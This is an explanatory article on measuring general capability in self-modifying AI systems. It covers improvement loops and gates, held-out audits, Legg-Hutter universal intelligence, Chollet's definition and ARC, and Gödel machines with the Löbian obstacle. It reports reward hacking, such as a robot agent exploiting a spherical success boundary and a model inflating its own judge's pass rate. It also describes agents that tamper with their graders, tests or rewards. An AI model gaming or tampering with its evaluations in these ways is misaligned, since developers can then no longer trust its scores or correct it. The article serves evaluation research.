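# Measuring general capability in self-modifying AI systems

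## What is a self-modifying AI system, and what is there to measure?

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to its own parameters (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), code, tools, memory or hardware. When each improved version makes the next changes, the process is called recursive self-improvement. For decades this was a thought experiment. The organisers of a workshop at ICLR (2026), a large machine-learning conference, now describe language-model agents that rewrite their own codebases or prompts, and they expect such loops to move from laboratories into production.

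Here, an agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files or web pages, calling tools and acting on the results until it reaches a stopping point. Its harness is the code around the model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and search. An agent that edits its model or harness needs a standard for deciding which edits to keep. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes such a standard in its definition of self-improvement. A system improves itself when it helps produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, and some evaluator defines "better". The evaluator returns a score on particular tasks, but the developer usually wants to know whether the system has become more capable in general, which the score may not show.

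### From Good to the first working systems

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces the idea of self-improving AI back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this technological feedback process does not need a single program rewriting its own code. A research organisation made up of people, AI agents and automated tests could also run it. After Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, named the single-program version "seed AI", meaning an AI that can learn new things and also change its own architecture.

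Programs that altered themselves existed well before language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces their history through EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s. EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could modify and test. Much of its success depended on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. The system could generate changes far more easily than it could judge them. From 1987 on, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on programs that improve their own learning procedures, including a learner that could undo its modifications when they failed to speed up its long-run gains. In 2003 he proposed the Gödel machine, which would accept a change to its code only after proving that the change helps.

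Older systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, where most random edits are useless. Language models can propose sensible edits in ordinary text and code, which made self-modification practical. STOP (2023) is a program that improves other programs and then improves itself. Gödel Agent (2024) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) rewrite their own code and evaluate the new versions by test results, without proving that the changes are improvements.

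### The loop, in three rounds

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent 50 bug reports, each with automated tests that pass only when the bug is fixed, and the agent fixes 20. The developer then lets the agent edit its own prompts, memory and harness. The only rule is that a new version replaces the old one if it fixes more of the 50 bugs.

In round one the agent reads the logs of its 30 failures. Many of its edits landed on the wrong line because its file viewer shows no line numbers. The agent patches the viewer to print them. The patched copy attempts all 50 tasks and fixes 24, so it becomes the current version.

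In round two the agent adds an instruction to its own prompt to write a plan before touching any file. The modified copy fixes 23, and the rule discards it.

In round three, the logs include four failures in one date-handling library, whose tests expect every time in UTC, the international reference time. The agent adds a note to its memory to convert times to UTC before comparing them. The new copy fixes 27, which meets the rule for keeping it.

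The score has risen from 40% to 54% in three rounds of a cycle that proposes a change, scores it, and keeps or rejects it. The improver is the part of the system that proposes changes, which here is the agent itself. The gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects them, which here compares two totals. The development signal is the scores and feedback that guide the improver and the gate, including the totals and the failure logs.

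The two accepted changes raised the gate score by almost the same amount, four bugs and three, but they differ in how widely they apply. Line numbers should help with nearly any file in any project, while the UTC note helps with one library and could do harm in a project whose tests expect local time. The rejected planning step may have been a good idea, because language models often give different answers on repeated runs, and a rerun could easily move the total by one bug in 50. An accepted change that brings no real improvement on the tasks the developer cares about is a false promotion, and the UTC note may turn out to be one.

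Some gates check much less than this. *RSI-Env* (2026) is an environment in which an agent may retrain its model, edit its harness or do both. Its controller tests only whether a replacement loads and produces output, so evidence that the new version is better has to come from the agent's own experiments.

### What can change

The invented agent changed its memory and its harness. The table lists other parts it could have changed, ordered from the most temporary change to the most physical.

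| What changes | In the coding agent | A published example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to one task | It rewrites a failed fix after reading the test error | Self-Refine |
| Memory and prompts | It stores the UTC note | GEPA, which rewrites prompts after reflecting on past attempts |
| Harness | It adds line numbers to the file viewer | Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Parameters | It trains its model on its own successful fixes | STaR, which trains on reasoning that reached correct answers |
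| Improver | It rewrites the routine that turns failure logs into proposals | STOP |
| Gate | It replaces the 50 tasks, or the rule that compares totals | Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves its graders along with its agents |
| Hardware | It runs the same model on faster chips | AlphaEvolve, in part: it searches for better algorithms and chip designs |

Only the top row falls outside self-modification proper, because correcting an answer leaves the agent unchanged for the next task. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) sets a stricter condition for coding agents, under which they must keep the update, reuse it, and do better afterwards.

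Some lasting changes are easier for a developer to inspect than others. Ren and colleagues divide an agent into its model parameters and its scaffold, meaning its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Scaffold changes are usually quick and easy to reverse, while parameter updates take more resources and affect behaviour broadly. A developer can read the patch to the file viewer and guess which tasks it will affect, but nobody can do that with a change to billions of parameters. Developers therefore have to rely almost entirely on tests to learn what a parameter update did.

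Changes to the improver and the gate raise a different problem, because they alter the process that produces and selects later changes. If the hypothetical agent swapped its 50 bug reports for easier ones, its score would jump while its skill stayed the same, and scores from before and after the swap would no longer be comparable.

### What present systems change

The 2026 surveys agree that most systems change one part at a time. Chen, Wang and Qu sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what each one improves. Of these, 393 concern behaviour during use (answers, memory, skills and harness), 340 concern training a model on data or rewards it generated itself, 318 concern the evaluator, 139 concern automated AI research, and 60 concern theory, limits and safety. The counts show where researchers are active but are little evidence of what works, because 74% of the papers date from 2026, keyword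 rules did most of the sorting, and some of the papers are off topic. Nearly all of the work improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator. The survey found that agents that edit their own harness almost always change a single sandboxed component.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read the full texts of a smaller set of studies. They found 114 that run an improvement loop and report the result, 90 of which describe their own system as recursively self-improving. In 52 of those 90, the changed part belonged to the system that ran the loop. Another 25 changed something the system later used, and 13 improved a separate target, so "self-improving" describes them only loosely. In 14 studies the system changed its own evaluator, scoring rubric or tests, and 8 of these reported no fixed outside reference for the new evaluator. The totals are approximate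 because an AI assistant first classified the studies, and in a random sample of 30 its labels matched a human reader's final labels 81% of the time.

Fewer systems change several parts at once. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several recent systems that edit only the harness, and one, SIA, that updates both the harness and the model's weights. In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that schedules changes to data, harness and model. They also surveyed 45 recent systems and found that 69% of them improve against something a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. They argue that such gains show competence in the machine-checkable part of a subject, but leave open whether it extends to the parts where people settle correctness by argument, replication or measurement. The coding agent's 50 bugs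 are in the machine-checkable part.

*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reported in July that AI could already optimise small parts of its own software, but no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak that humans still decide which part of the code the AI should work on, and that verification is the real gap on the way to autonomous systems.

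### Tests, and what makes a test independent

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, which let people compare systems or versions of one system. The coding agent's 50 bug reports are a small benchmark. They are also its development signal, because the agent's loop used them to choose changes.

A held-out task is one that played no part in any choice about the system, and a task can lose that status. Suppose the developer sets aside 50 more bug reports from other projects as held-out tasks. If the developer then runs the round-one and round-three versions on them and ships whichever does better, the tasks are no longer held out, and the shipped version's scores on them slightly overstate its ability. Chen, Zhu and Zheng count this as a common fault. Of their 90 studies, 14 also used their evaluation tasks for some selection, such as picking the best saved version.

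An audit evaluates the system using tasks and a grader that were not used to choose the changes. New tasks are not enough if the same judge grades them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a 2026 experiment by Chenyu Zhou in which a model was trained against its own judgement of its answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while hidden exact-match accuracy, which compares each answer with the known correct one, stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so a new judge may not be independent.

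### Four questions that a rising score leaves open

Suppose the developer now audits the coding agent on the 50 locked tasks. The original version fixes 21 and the round-three version fixes 23, a gain of two where the development score showed seven. The developer may want to know any of four things:

1. Is this version better on the test?
2. Is it better in general?
3. Is it better at improving itself?
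4. Will the result still hold after the next change?

A version's test score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. It can rise by luck or through reward hacking, in which the system finds a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task. In a robotics project that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, Jiaming Wang's loop accepted a change only after it had passed replays, paired trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task, but over 123 rounds the robot never succeeded at the target task. The evaluator for reaching movements counted any position within a spherical boundary as a success, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the boundary's surface.

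General capability means performance under a stated budget across a wide, stated range of tasks, including tasks the system was not tuned on. The audit of the coding agent includes new projects but covers only bug repair, so it doesn't measure how well the agent writes a program from scratch or works in other fields, such as medicine or law. It would also mislead if it set no time limit and the new version took twice as long on each bug. A claim of general improvement therefore needs a task distribution, meaning a stated population of tasks with their weights. Two developers who weight the tasks differently can correctly reach different conclusions about which version is better.

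An agent that gets better at coding does not necessarily get better at improving coding agents. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a statement about the final system a product claim and a statement about how the improvement process behaves a process claim, and evidence for one does not carry over to the other. The invented agent fixed four more bugs after round one and three more after round three. Its improver may have got worse, or it may only have already made the easy repair. The improver may even have got better, since the agent uses the same file viewer to edit its own code, and line numbers may help it write better patches to itself. We can't tell which from the scores, because the improver and the system it works on changed together.

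A sound result for one version also can't be assumed to hold for the next. DataFoundry, a system that evolves tools for preparing data, performed best after two rounds, and a third lowered its score on finance tasks from 66.1 to 58.3. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) collects other cases in which early gains reversed, or in which a model had lost knowledge but the behaviour it kept hid the loss. In a fourth round, the coding agent might shorten its memory file to reduce computing costs and delete the UTC note along with the clutter. If the shorter file fixed two other bugs in the set of 50 and losing the note broke only one, the gate would accept the change, and the developer's audit would describe a version no longer in use.

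## Can general capability be defined as a number?

A single number for general capability would settle disagreements between developers who weight tasks differently only if one set of weights were better justified than all the others. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a set. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of the sentence mathematically.

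### A sum over every environment

In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The goal is contained in the reward: a chess environment pays out when the agent wins, and a bug-repair environment pays out when the tests pass. The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

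- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those with random elements.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments that pay out at most 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1.
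- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. This length depends on the computer that runs the program, so the definition fixes one, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of program.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns is usually behaving sensibly, and it scores higher on average with these weights.

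The formula puts some familiar cases in a plausible order. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does very well in one environment of modest weight and badly almost everywhere else, so it scores very low. A crude learning program that records which action led to reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit some regularity in many environments. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI scores highest. It considers every computable environment, weights each one by 2^(−K(μ)) and by how well that environment fits the history so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

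Nobody can compute Υ. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for its environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter accept this, and compare their definition to the definition of a random sequence, which nobody can check completely either. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular list of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passes all of them. Legg and Hutter therefore keep the ideal definition and treat every practical test as an approximation to it. The analogy fits self-modifying systems closely, since a system that keeps whatever changes raise its score on a fixed list of tests is selecting for passing those tests, whether or not it becomes more capable in general.

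### Sampling the sum

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) to estimate Υ. They generate programs from random bits, run each program as an environment, and average the agent's rewards. This sampling applies the formula's weights automatically, because each extra bit in a program halves the chance of drawing it. Since some programs never finish, they discard any program that needs more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action.

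Legg and Veness used a reference machine that runs BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added an instruction for randomness. They also ran each environment with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. In episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents scored in the order that Legg and Veness expected. From lowest to highest, they were the random agent, which scored zero, an agent that only tracks the average payoff of each action, three versions of Q-learning (a standard learning algorithm), and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. In shorter episodes, MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. An AIQ score therefore depends on episode length.

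The match with expectations shows that the approximation works as it should under the theory, but Legg and Veness acknowledge that it can't show that the theory measures intelligence. Their technique of testing an agent's old and new versions on the same sampled programs is useful even to a developer who rejects the theory, since it prevents one version from scoring higher only because its programs were easier.

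### Two agents and two reference machines

Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A is excellent at repairing bugs and poor at everything else, while agent B is fair at all three. The table gives their scores and each environment's weight on two reference machines.

| Environment | Agent A | Agent B | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing bugs | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
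| Writing new programs | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Answering medical questions | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Weighted total for A | | | 0.575 | 0.275 |
| Weighted total for B | | | 0.525 | 0.525 |

Agent A scores higher on machine 1 and agent B scores higher on machine 2, although neither agent has changed. A scores higher exactly when bug repair has more weight than the other two environments combined.

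A reference machine works like a programming language, and each language makes different things easy to write. Legg and Veness give the example of Lisp, which would put more weight on environments that can be described compactly with lists. A language built around logical rules would favour environments with a rule structure. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs with a translator, so switching machines changes K by no more than the translator's length. This result, the invariance theorem, justifies using K as a measure of complexity, but it does little to keep a ranking stable. A ten-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. In the example, changing program lengths by at most two bits reverses the order.

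*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2009) proved that a machine can be built to give any chosen environment weight 1/2 and all the others together as little weight as desired. The machine simulates the chosen environment when given the one-bit program "1", and every other program starts with a long string of zeros. With at least ten zeros, the other environments share a weight of at most 1/1,024. On a machine that favors bug repair in this way, A scores about 0.5 and B about 0.3. On one that favors writing new programs, A scores about 0.1 and B still scores about 0.3.

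In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some chosen policy, and gives no reward after the agent departs from it. If AIXI uses a machine that gives this environment enough weight, it obeys the policy, however foolish, unless the future reward it expects from doing so falls close to zero. Such an AIXI can score close to the minimum on a measure that uses an ordinary machine. Rigging the machine used in the measure can instead bring any computable policy, including doing nothing, very close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

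Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change the ranking, but argued that the choice should matter little as long as the machine is simple, for instance one with few internal states and symbols, and the agents are highly capable. AIQ offers some support, since its results stayed qualitatively the same when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the BF tape or swapped the order of rewards and observations. But these were all small variations on one machine. Researchers have also failed to find a principled way to choose a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to average over all machines according to how easily each one simulates the others, and proved that no stable average exists. Another approach is to require a short translator to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

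Leike and Hutter show that no version of a system can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Wherever two policies first act differently, some environment rewards the old policy forever and gives the new one nothing. A developer therefore cannot avoid weights by accepting only new versions that meet this standard, because even a great improvement would fail it. The developer can still apply the standard to a stated list of environments, but then somebody has to choose the list.

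Equal weights are not neutral either. Hibbard considers finite environments that never return to the same state, and gives all environments of the same size the same weight. Every agent then gets the same score, because in this collection the past contains no information about the future. One agent can score higher than another only if the weights favour environments with some pattern to learn.

### Which environments ought to count most?

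Even with an agreed machine, simple environments dominate the sum. An environment with a 10-bit program gets about a million times the weight of one with a 30-bit program. Hibbard points out that an agent can get ahead through a few lucky early choices in a simple environment, and a better agent may never catch up in hard environments, which carry almost no weight.

The AIQ experiments give an idea of what these heavily weighted environments are like. Nearly 40% of the valid BF programs were ten symbols long or shorter, and Legg and Veness found those with fewer than five symbols uninteresting. But many programs of around 30 symbols produced environments that they could not make sense of. Two successive versions of a modern coding agent would probably both do well in the environments produced by short programs, so the differences their developer cares about would appear only many decimal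 places into the score.

Hibbard suggests giving harder environments more weight. Occam's razor is a reason to prefer short programs as answers, but the programs in Υ are environments that test the agent, and longer ones are usually harder. But some long programs are easy. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. The weights also can't keep growing with complexity, because the sum over infinitely many environments would then have no finite limit.

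*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) replaces the sum with a vote. Each environment counts as one vote for whichever agent earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. Because there are infinitely many votes, Alexander decides the winner with an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of voters count as winning. The resulting comparison is consistent (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) and simple enough to prove theorems about. However, it can't be used as a test, because mathematicians can prove that suitable ultrafilters exist but can't exhibit one, and with a finite list of environments, a single environment decides every comparison.

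The other solution is to choose weights that reflect the world in which the agent will work. Hibbard recommends basing the reference machine on an ordinary numerical programming language, because numerical programs describe the physical world well. Legg and Hutter suggest in their survey *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that complexity could be measured relative to background knowledge such as Wikipedia. Environments that fit this knowledge would then be simpler and get more weight. Both proposals are sensible, but they make the measure depend on a judgment about which tasks matter, so it is no longer universal. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a family of "weighted intelligence measures" that allows any non-negative weights, and Υ is one member of it.

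### Skill, or the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues against measuring intelligence by performance at all. He says a developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so a high score may reflect the developer's effort more than the system itself. Υ has this weakness too. Leike and Hutter show that a finite table of AIXI's first actions can score as close to AIXI as you like if it covers enough steps. Legg and Hutter say that a system with a high Υ works well in a huge range of situations, and that it doesn't matter to them whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

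Chollet instead defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a stated scope of tasks. Roughly, a system gets more credit for reaching a given level of skill on tasks that differ more from what it has already seen, and less credit the more prior knowledge and practice it needed. By this definition, the coding agent from the earlier example did not become more intelligent when it added its note about time zones. The note is stored knowledge that improves its score on one library but doesn't help it learn the next unfamiliar library faster. To measure intelligence in Chollet's sense, the developer would give the old and new versions the same unfamiliar library, documentation and number of attempts, and compare how far each gets.

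Chollet's formula is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a self-improving system has become more general, but it averages over a scope of tasks, so someone still has to choose the tasks and their weights. It also measures prior knowledge and experience by the lengths of shortest programs, which makes it incomputable and dependent on the choice of reference machine. The formula is also hard to apply to a large language model in practice, because nobody knows how much of what the model absorbed in training is relevant to a given task.

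The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is Chollet's attempt at a usable test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, to equalise solvers' prior knowledge. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on one of the non-public sets of the first version within a cost limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing, so a score can depend on the budget. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published a harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025, and reports the cost per task alongside the score. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games with no instructions, which is closer to Chollet's definition because the system must discover the goal and the rules by acting. Scores on different versions are not comparable,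 so a higher ARC score shows progress only between systems tested on the same version under the same limits.

### A profile of abilities

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, and colleagues have spent more than 25 years adapting psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, to machines. In the C-Test, from 1998, the test-taker gives the next item in a sequence of letters, much as in an IQ test, except that a formula sets the difficulty. The sequence a, d, g, j has complexity 9, and harder sequences have higher values. The formula counts a program's running time as well as its length, so a computer can calculate this complexity, unlike K. Even so, Legg and Veness report that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program took over two trillion program runs.

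Tests of this kind can fail in a way that IQ tests for people generally don't. Legg and Hutter, in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, point out that psychologists can safely assume a person is not just a collection of special-purpose algorithms for answering IQ questions. A computer may be just that, and self-modification to raise the test score is a good way to produce such a program. Later work moved from sequences to interactive environments. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed one such test as a step towards a universal one. When Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and others tried a simplified interactive test in 2011, people did no better than a basic Q-learning program. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments were too random in structure to give people any advantage. Whether or not they are right, it would be odd to conclude that the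 program had human-level general capability.

Recent work measures capability on several scales instead of as a single number. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues defined 18 scales for the kinds of reasoning and knowledge a question demands. A language model rates existing test questions on each scale. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 language models and used the profiles to predict which individual questions a model would get right. The predictions were correct about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Zhou and colleagues also found that some benchmarks measure something other than what their names suggest.

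A profile is more useful to a developer than a total. In the three-environment example, it would show that A is strong in one area and B is fair in all three. It can also help predict performance on tasks outside the original benchmark, as long as somebody can rate those tasks on the same scales. But these predictions work only if systems that can answer hard questions can also answer easier ones of the same kind. That may not be true of a self-modifying system that has learned the quirks of the questions, so each new version needs its own profile.

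### Generality relative to what?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes the weighting of tasks part of the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a relation between an agent and a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a way of scoring performance, and a budget for computing, memory, number of attempts, time and tool use. The agent must meet nine conditions, including breadth (it succeeds on nearly all tasks drawn from the distribution), transfer (experience with some tasks helps with others) and robustness to small changes in the tasks. Majumdar argues that without the distribution and the budget, the claim "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning, so it is neither true nor false.

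Generality provably depends on the distribution. An agent that does one task well and another badly passes if the distribution contains only the first task and fails if it contains only the second. Majumdar also shows that an agent's worst average over all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task. In the earlier example that score is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, so B ranks higher without any need for weights. The guarantee is fragile, though, because adding one task that B can't do lowers its worst score to zero.

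Majumdar's most striking claim concerns "cliff sets", groups of tasks on which the agent's performance collapses and which a small shift in the distribution can introduce. The theorem shows that breadth can fail after a shift larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that "arbitrarily small perturbations" of the distribution can destroy generality. Suppose the definition allows failure on 10% of tasks and the agent currently fails on 4%. New tasks that the agent always fails would have to make up more than 6.25% of the mix before it exceeded the limit. An arbitrarily small shift is enough only when the agent is already at the limit. The theorem on robustness has a similar gap. Its conclusion is that the robustness condition fails if a change harms any share of the tasks, however small, but the condition explicitly allows some share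 of failures, so the proof works only when that allowance is zero.

A developer can measure how far a version is from breaching the limit, and should expect that margin to shrink if users bring harder tasks than the test contained. Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can correctly certify this kind of generality for every agent, though this result is more about proving generality than defining it.

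Majumdar's argument weakens the other definitions less than its rhetoric suggests, because each already specifies a distribution or something close to it. Υ fits the scheme if the distribution is the set of weights 2^(−K(μ)) on a stated reference machine and the budget is unlimited. Chollet's definition specifies a scope of tasks, and the 18 scales describe what tasks demand, so a developer can apply a profile to another distribution. Majumdar's argument does rule out an overall ranking that holds regardless of which tasks people care about, but Leike and Hutter had already shown that Υ doesn't provide one.

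### An agent that changes itself

Universal intelligence, Υ, gives a self-modifying agent a single score that doesn't change as the agent improves. The agent π is a rule that maps the entire history so far to the next action, so what it learns on day 3 can change what it does on day 100. Learning, writing notes and even rewriting a harness are all part of this one rule. Υ scores the whole rule, so the score already includes every improvement the agent will ever make.

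The developer has to compare snapshots to tell whether the coding agent has become more capable. The developer treats the original version and the round-three version as separate agents, each with an empty history and its own score. The later snapshot may well score lower if its changes help with bug repair but hurt performance on other tasks. Alexander makes a related distinction between the agents in that theory, which are fixed rules that don't change from one environment to the next, and a chess rating such as Elo, which tracks a player who may improve between games.

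The alternatives to Υ are easier to apply to snapshots of a system. Majumdar labels an agent by the number of updates it has gone through and counts those updates against the budget. Chollet separates the system that acquires skills from the skill programs it produces. Gaining a new skill then counts as ordinary learning, and the system becomes more or less intelligent only when the part that acquires skills changes. That part is close to what work on self-improvement calls the improver.

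A deeper problem appears when the agent can access its own code or rewards. Υ assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and that only actions, observations and rewards pass between them. Legg and Hutter noticed one way this separation can fail. They wrote that if the agent had complete control over its rewards, the framework would become meaningless, because a perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward forever. They suggested a separate goal system that observes the environment and gives out the reward.

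Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011) describes an agent that can also change its own code, because its every output includes the code it will run at the next step. In a scenario called the Simpleton Gambit, the environment offers the agent the maximum reward forever if it replaces itself with a trivial program that can do nothing useful. An agent that maximises reward accepts, so it scores perfectly in that environment but loses nearly all of its capability. In a companion paper of the same year, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code, and the agent can tamper with its own inputs. The reward-maximising agent then gives itself perfect rewards and otherwise acts only to keep its code intact.

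These are thought experiments about ideal agents, but a coding agent that can edit its own tests could fail in the same way. A number for general capability is meaningful only while the agent can't tamper with the grader, and writing that assumption into a formula doesn't prevent tampering.

In 2012 Orseau and Ring proposed a measure for agents that are entirely part of their environment. It scores a starting program by what happens after somebody places it in the world, which runs the program, sets its speed and may alter it. The score is no longer a property of the program alone, because the same code can score differently on a different computer.

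## Can any procedure prove that a modified version is better?

The coding agent's gate compares two totals, so a worthless change can pass it by luck. A gate that required a mathematical proof of improvement would not depend on luck. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-modifying system designed around such a gate.

### Rewriting only after a proof

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its designers also give it axioms, which are statements that a proof may take for granted. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's starting code, the resources each operation uses and what the designers know about the environment. They also define a utility function, usually the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

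The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof. The machine switches to a rewrite when it finds a valid proof that switching now gives higher expected utility than keeping the current code. The rewrite may change any of the software, including the proof searcher. It may even change the utility function, if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one.

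Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The proof must show that switching now is better than keeping the current code and continuing to search, since the search may find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber therefore calls every accepted rewrite globally optimal. His theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, and it establishes optimality only relative to them. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

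Some of these proofs are easy. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to install. It is much harder to prove that the coding agent's line numbers raise expected utility. That proof would need axioms about which bugs people will report in future, and about how numbered lines affect a language model with billions of parameters. Nobody knows how to write those axioms, and a stronger theorem prover would speed up the search without supplying them.

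The search for a proof is also slow. The initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, giving longer programs a smaller share of the time. In a language with 50 instructions, a proof-writing program 20 instructions long gets about one part in 10^34. Schmidhuber proves that the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best proof-writing program would, but in this example the constant is about 10^34. The machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after finding a proof that justifies the replacement.

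A Gödel machine also has a limit that more computing can't remove. It must pass over every improvement it can't prove, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, because he thinks humans can't do much either if no proof exists. But developers often adopt changes without proof. They would add line numbers to a file viewer after a few good trials, while a Gödel machine would first need a proof that the change was an improvement.

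### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Suppose a Gödel machine could replace its proof searcher with a slightly faster one. The new version will also act only on what it has proved. To approve the change, the old version must show, without knowing what the new version's proofs will be, that they will be reliable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that the straightforward way of formalising this runs into a problem they called the Löbian obstacle.

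Löb's theorem, named after the logician Martin Löb, says that if a system can prove a statement of the form "if this system can prove P, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove all its own proofs reliable would be able to prove "if this system can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and so, by the theorem, it could prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own reliability, and an agent that relies on the system can't prove the reliability of a successor that relies on it too. The agent can prove the reliability of a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

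Schmidhuber's theorem describes what follows once a self-modifying machine has found a proof that a rewrite is better, but it does not guarantee that such a proof exists. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines this problem for an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of its environment. In the paper's model, one simple design cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite. Another trusts its successors too easily and falls into the procrastination paradox, in which each version puts off an important task because it is confident that the next will do it, so the task never gets done.

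Researchers have proposed several partial remedies:

- **Let the successor think but not act.** *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that it is easier to accept a proof about one particular action than to approve in advance whatever another agent will decide. In that paper's proposal, the successor only proves theorems and the first agent still takes every action.
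- **Weaken the rules of belief.** Löb's theorem needs an agent that believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it believes them, and believes every theorem of its own logic. Most standard models of rational agents have these rules. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two logics that avoid the obstacle and keep a plausible account of knowledge and belief.
- **Reason with probabilities.** Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, used this opening to prove some first results for agents that maximise expected utility.
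- **Settle for approximate trust.** *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) drops exact self-verification and requires only that the system trust its successor approximately, over a limited period.

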